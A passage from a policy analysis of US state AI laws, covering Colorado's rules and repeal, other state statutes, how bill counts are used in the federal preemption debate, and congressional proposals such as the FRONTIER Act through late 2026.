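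The most important disagreement is over when software materially influences a decision. The October draft presumes that it does if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who reads an application carefully, rejects it and happens to agree with the ranking would indeed trigger the presumption, but the employer can rebut it by showing that the recruiter reviewed the application independently. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and any employer could claim that its staff had barely glanced at the software's output.

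Crenshaw also argues that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft demands more. But the law's definition also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. The Chamber has a stronger objection, which is that deployers would have to name every source of personal data, including upstream sources they may never have dealt with. However, the law mentions "sources" separately from "categories", which suggests that categories alone are not enough.

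By contrast, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations welcomed the draft rules as a step forward, but argued that deployers could still use several provisions to avoid responsibility for harm.

HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would file an injunction motion or an amended complaint in its lawsuit within 28 days of Colorado adopting either rules or new legislation. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the case as continuing in October, with enforcement suspended, but it is not a strong source because it wrongly attributes risk programmes and impact assessments to the replacement law. The case was probably still open in December, but it is unclear whether xAI will challenge the new law. Repeal removes the duty to prevent discrimination, presumably the main target of the equal protection claim. Companies must still make disclosures, so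 xAI could continue to argue that Colorado is compelling speech.

### Utah, Illinois and California

The other 2024 laws on business use of AI require much less than Colorado's did. Utah's S 149 took effect in May 2024, before any of the others. It originally required people in licensed occupations, such as doctors, to disclose upfront when a client was interacting with generative AI, while most other businesses had to disclose it only if the customer asked. Utah narrowed the disclosure duty in 2025. Under the act, a company also cannot escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI for a misleading statement. The act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax some regulations for companies while they test a product.

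Illinois's H 3773 amends the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against any protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for any of those groups and requires employers to give notice that they are using AI. A one-line summary based on the bill as introduced describes a much narrower law, because that version dealt with "predictive data analytics" and barred employers from considering an applicant's race, or a zip code as a proxy for race.

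An Illinois employer using the same ranking software would not need a risk programme or impact assessment. But if the ranking had a discriminatory effect, the employer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, and the affected person could bring a claim. On this point the Illinois law is stricter than Colorado's 2024 act. The Illinois notice provision refers to "an employee", so it is unclear from the text alone whether employers must also notify job applicants.

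Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. It places no limits on how anyone uses AI. xAI sued over this law as well, in December 2025. Jenner & Block reports that a district court refused to block the law and that xAI appealed.

California's SB 1047, the most ambitious AI bill of 2024, never became law. It would have required safety assessments, outside audits and a way to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. It got further than most bills on NCSL's list, passing both chambers in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. SB 53 counts toward the 2025 total of enactments.

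## What the counts are used to argue about state and federal regulation

Colorado's AI Act became a standard example in a wider dispute over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. Congress could override them because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Supporters and opponents of preemption have both cited counts of state bills as evidence.

### Who cited the 2024 figures

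The most direct argument from the 2024 figures is an open letter by state legislators, published by IAPP. Its 62 signatories, from 32 states, include Robert Rodriguez, the Senate sponsor of Colorado's act. They cite the 31 states with AI laws or resolutions, up from 18 in 2023, to show that states are acting while Congress probably will not. They compare AI with data privacy and write that Congress last passed a major privacy law in 1998. The letter is less careful with its examples than with its totals, since it lists Texas among the states that set up advisory bodies and passed deepfake laws in 2024, although the Texas legislature did not meet that year. The letter also went to the Maryland General Assembly as committee testimony.

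IPWatchdog used the figures only as background in its review. It expected some federal AI legislation in 2025 or later and took no position on whether federal law should override state laws. Miller (2024), in *US states are moving to regulate AI, but ambitious laws meet resistance*, wrote that 45 states had passed at least one AI law, probably misreading the count of 45 states that introduced bills. That claim would make the patchwork of state laws look much worse than it was.

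When Congress took up preemption in 2025, people on both sides mostly cited totals other than NCSL's 2024 count. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) gave nearly 700 bills for 2024, close to MultiState's running count and well above NCSL's. On the same day in May, NCSL (2025) cited about 550 bills from the 2025 session in at least 45 states. The number of states matched the 2024 figure by coincidence. In March 2026, David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, spoke of 1,200 state bills that year.

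### The case for preemption

Sacks complained that 50 states were going in 50 different directions, and the Trump administration argues that such a patchwork threatens innovation and national security. The counts support the premise that many states legislate on AI. The argument for preemption also requires that the laws bind the same companies, that the duties differ enough to be costly, and that one federal rule would do better.

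A company that offers one AI product nationwide, such as a chatbot, faces the laws of many states at once, but most state AI rules for business are narrower. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 26 laws that put mandates on private developers or deployers, and 15 of them cover deployers in a particular industry or use. California requires food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a person, and Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency, so hardly any company will have to follow both laws.

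Health insurance is a better test of whether the duties conflict, because several states regulate the same practice. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers or their reviewers from denying care based on AI alone. Texas forbids automated systems from making adverse decisions, and Illinois's 2024 law leaves those decisions to a clinical peer. An insurer that has a qualified clinician decide every denial would meet the main requirement in all four states, though Maryland also requires performance reviews and audits.

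Chatbots are a harder case. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, describes disclosure rules that vary by state. New York requires AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Maine requires a clear notice but sets no schedule, while Utah requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to give notice before use and whenever the user asks. One product could satisfy all of these rules by following the strictest on each point. But the states define chatbots differently, so a company must first work out which laws apply to it, and each new state adds to that legal work. This is probably the best argument based on the patchwork of state laws, but a count of bills can't show how much the work costs.

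Whether a single federal rule would work better than state laws depends on what it requires. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have stopped states from restricting the design and performance of AI systems, but it would not have replaced those restrictions with federal duties. It would have given companies uniformity by removing protections for consumers. The argument for preemption became stronger in 2026, when members of Congress proposed a federal standard.

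### The case for the states

Opponents of preemption begin with Congress's failure to pass a general AI law. PYMNTS (2025) quotes an analyst named Canada, apparently the co-author of NCSL's 2024 report, who attributes the large number of state proposals to this failure. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it illegal to publish intimate images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. As Brookings points out, the act does not preempt state law, so federal and state rules on the same harm now operate together.

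Legislators from both parties have sponsored state AI laws. Democrats sponsored about 75% of the 210 industry-related bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, but Republicans sponsored about 41% of those that passed. Republican bills more often dealt with liability protections and government use, and Democratic bills with transparency and consumer protection.

There is less evidence for the claim that state experiments show what works. Legislators learn from one another. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that New York's governor signed a law on the most advanced models on condition that legislators amend it to match California's almost exactly. The signatories of the open letter also belong to a working group that drafts model bills for several states. But this mostly shows which laws legislators can pass and companies will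 accept. A state has to enforce a law for some time to learn whether it protects anyone, and Colorado never enforced its law, which was the most ambitious.

### From counts to burdens

Most state AI bills would not impose any obligations on companies. Gluck and colleagues sorted NCSL's list of 1,033 bills from 2025 by whether they set obligations for industry, and report that 30.1% did. Their subtotals are 295 bills with obligations and 685 without, and 295 is 30.1% of the combined 980. The percentage therefore leaves out 53 bills, probably because the researchers did not classify them. Counting those bills would put the share between 28.6% and 33.7%, depending on how many set obligations.

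The finding is a useful check on NCSL's labels. In September 2025, 475 bills had the label "Private Sector Use", about 60% more than the 295 that set obligations. Gluck and colleagues, who seem to have put each bill in a single category, placed only 10.5% under private sector use and 12.5% under government use. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* likewise found public-sector governance to be the most common theme, with 223 bills.

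The share also depends heavily on which bills are on the list. Gluck and colleagues' own list of 210 bills leaves out those that mention AI only in passing or change criminal law, as well as bills on subjects such as elections and housing. It includes bills on government use if they were likely to affect private suppliers. About 76% of the bills on that list would set obligations for industry, because the researchers chose bills for their effect on companies.

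Private-sector mandates make up a smaller share of the bills that become law. For 2025, MultiState counted 26 laws with private-sector mandates, 65 on deepfakes, 19 with mandates only for the public sector and 26 with no mandates. The Institute for Family Studies used data from NCSL and MultiState to examine 276 laws from 2023 to 2025, and found private-sector mandates in 33.

| Source of the analysis | What it covers | Share with duties for business |
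|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues, NCSL's list | 980 classified bills, 2025 | 30% |
| Gluck and colleagues, own list | 210 bills, 2025 | 76% |
| MultiState | 136 laws, 2025 | 19% |
| Institute for Family Studies | 276 laws, 2023–2025 | 12% |
| Kentucky's copy of NCSL's list | 68 laws and resolutions, 2024 | 9% |

The Institute for Family Studies concludes that rules in only 12 states hardly amount to a dangerous patchwork. That count is probably too low, because the 26 laws MultiState lists from 2025 alone come from 13 states. Some of the other laws can also hurt companies. MultiState treats most deepfake laws as rules on individual conduct, but Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people, carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI has sued to stop it.

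A few laws can also be a heavy burden if they come from large states. California and Texas passed 12 of the 26 laws on MultiState's list, and a national company can hardly avoid either state. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The number of other states with AI laws on other subjects matters little to such a company.

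This reply is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but it is a different complaint from the one about a patchwork. If California's law sets the practice for the whole country, companies have one rule to follow, written by legislators whom most Americans did not elect. Both problems could still occur together. By early 2026, legislators in six more states had introduced bills on catastrophic risks from advanced models, and most of those bills would have added to California's requirements. One Illinois bill, for example, would have required an outside auditor.

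### Colorado as evidence for both sides

Supporters of preemption can cite Colorado's reversal as proof that a state passed a law it could not make work. Governor Polis said he would prefer a federal framework. Supporters of state regulation can answer that legislators corrected the law before any court ruled on it, and that no other state copied it in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it.

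Consumer advocates argue instead that industry and the federal government pressed Colorado into giving up useful protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the act's replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure can't be the whole explanation, because legislators had tried to narrow the act before that pressure began, but the timing of the repeal suggests that it contributed.

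### NCSL's own part in the dispute

NCSL also takes positions on AI regulation itself. It adopted a policy directive on AI in 2024, and later wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee to oppose the moratorium, which it said would also nullify existing state laws. Its press release on the letter cited its own count of bills as evidence that states were leading on AI regulation. In December 2025, its task force opposed preemption. The task force also uses NCSL's research, including the May 2024 maps of AI bills that NCSL made for it.

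NCSL's stake in the debate is a reason to check its counts, but not to distrust them. NCSL would gain little by inflating them, because a high total also helps its opponents. Advocates can cite the same 1,000 bills to argue that states are filling a gap or that companies face chaos. NCSL also lists the individual bills, so other researchers can reclassify them, as Gluck and colleagues did. The greater risk is in citing the headline total, which makes the states look more active as regulators than they are.

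### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

House Republicans put the moratorium into the 2025 budget bill. According to Brookings, the draft covered any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace human decisions, which is broad enough to include much ordinary software. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the budget act became law in July without it. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were trying again. By early December, congressional leaders had left preemption out of the annual defence bill.

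President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order can pressure states, but a president cannot repeal their laws, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued at the time. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

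In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The statement would only set out the FTC's view, which courts would not have to accept.

State legislators continued to pass AI bills in 2026, including Minnesota's ban, Colorado's replacement act, and Illinois Senate Bill 315, on the transparency of the largest models.

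In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in Congress. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined preemption of state laws with federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft would replace minimum standards set by states with a federal limit on how strict regulation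 could be.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower proposal, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers, protect minors and apply their general laws to AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains in its summary that the ban concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. None of the business rules on NCSL's 2024 list, including Colorado's, deals with such risks, so the bill would apparently leave them all in place. The 2024 totals therefore have little bearing on the bill, which is the leading proposal in Congress.

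The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones. This would answer Haworth's objection, but a developer could still face stricter rules in some states than in others, which is what supporters of preemption wanted to end. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which is hard when a state law is stricter than the federal act on audits but looser on reporting.

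The courts have not settled the matter either. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to the Minnesota ban in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of almost three months in suing and on the lack of irreparable harm. The ruling therefore does little to resolve whether the ban is constitutional, and it does not address preemption, because xAI's claim rests on free speech. As of late November, no court appears to have accepted the FTC's theory that federal law already overrides state AI laws.
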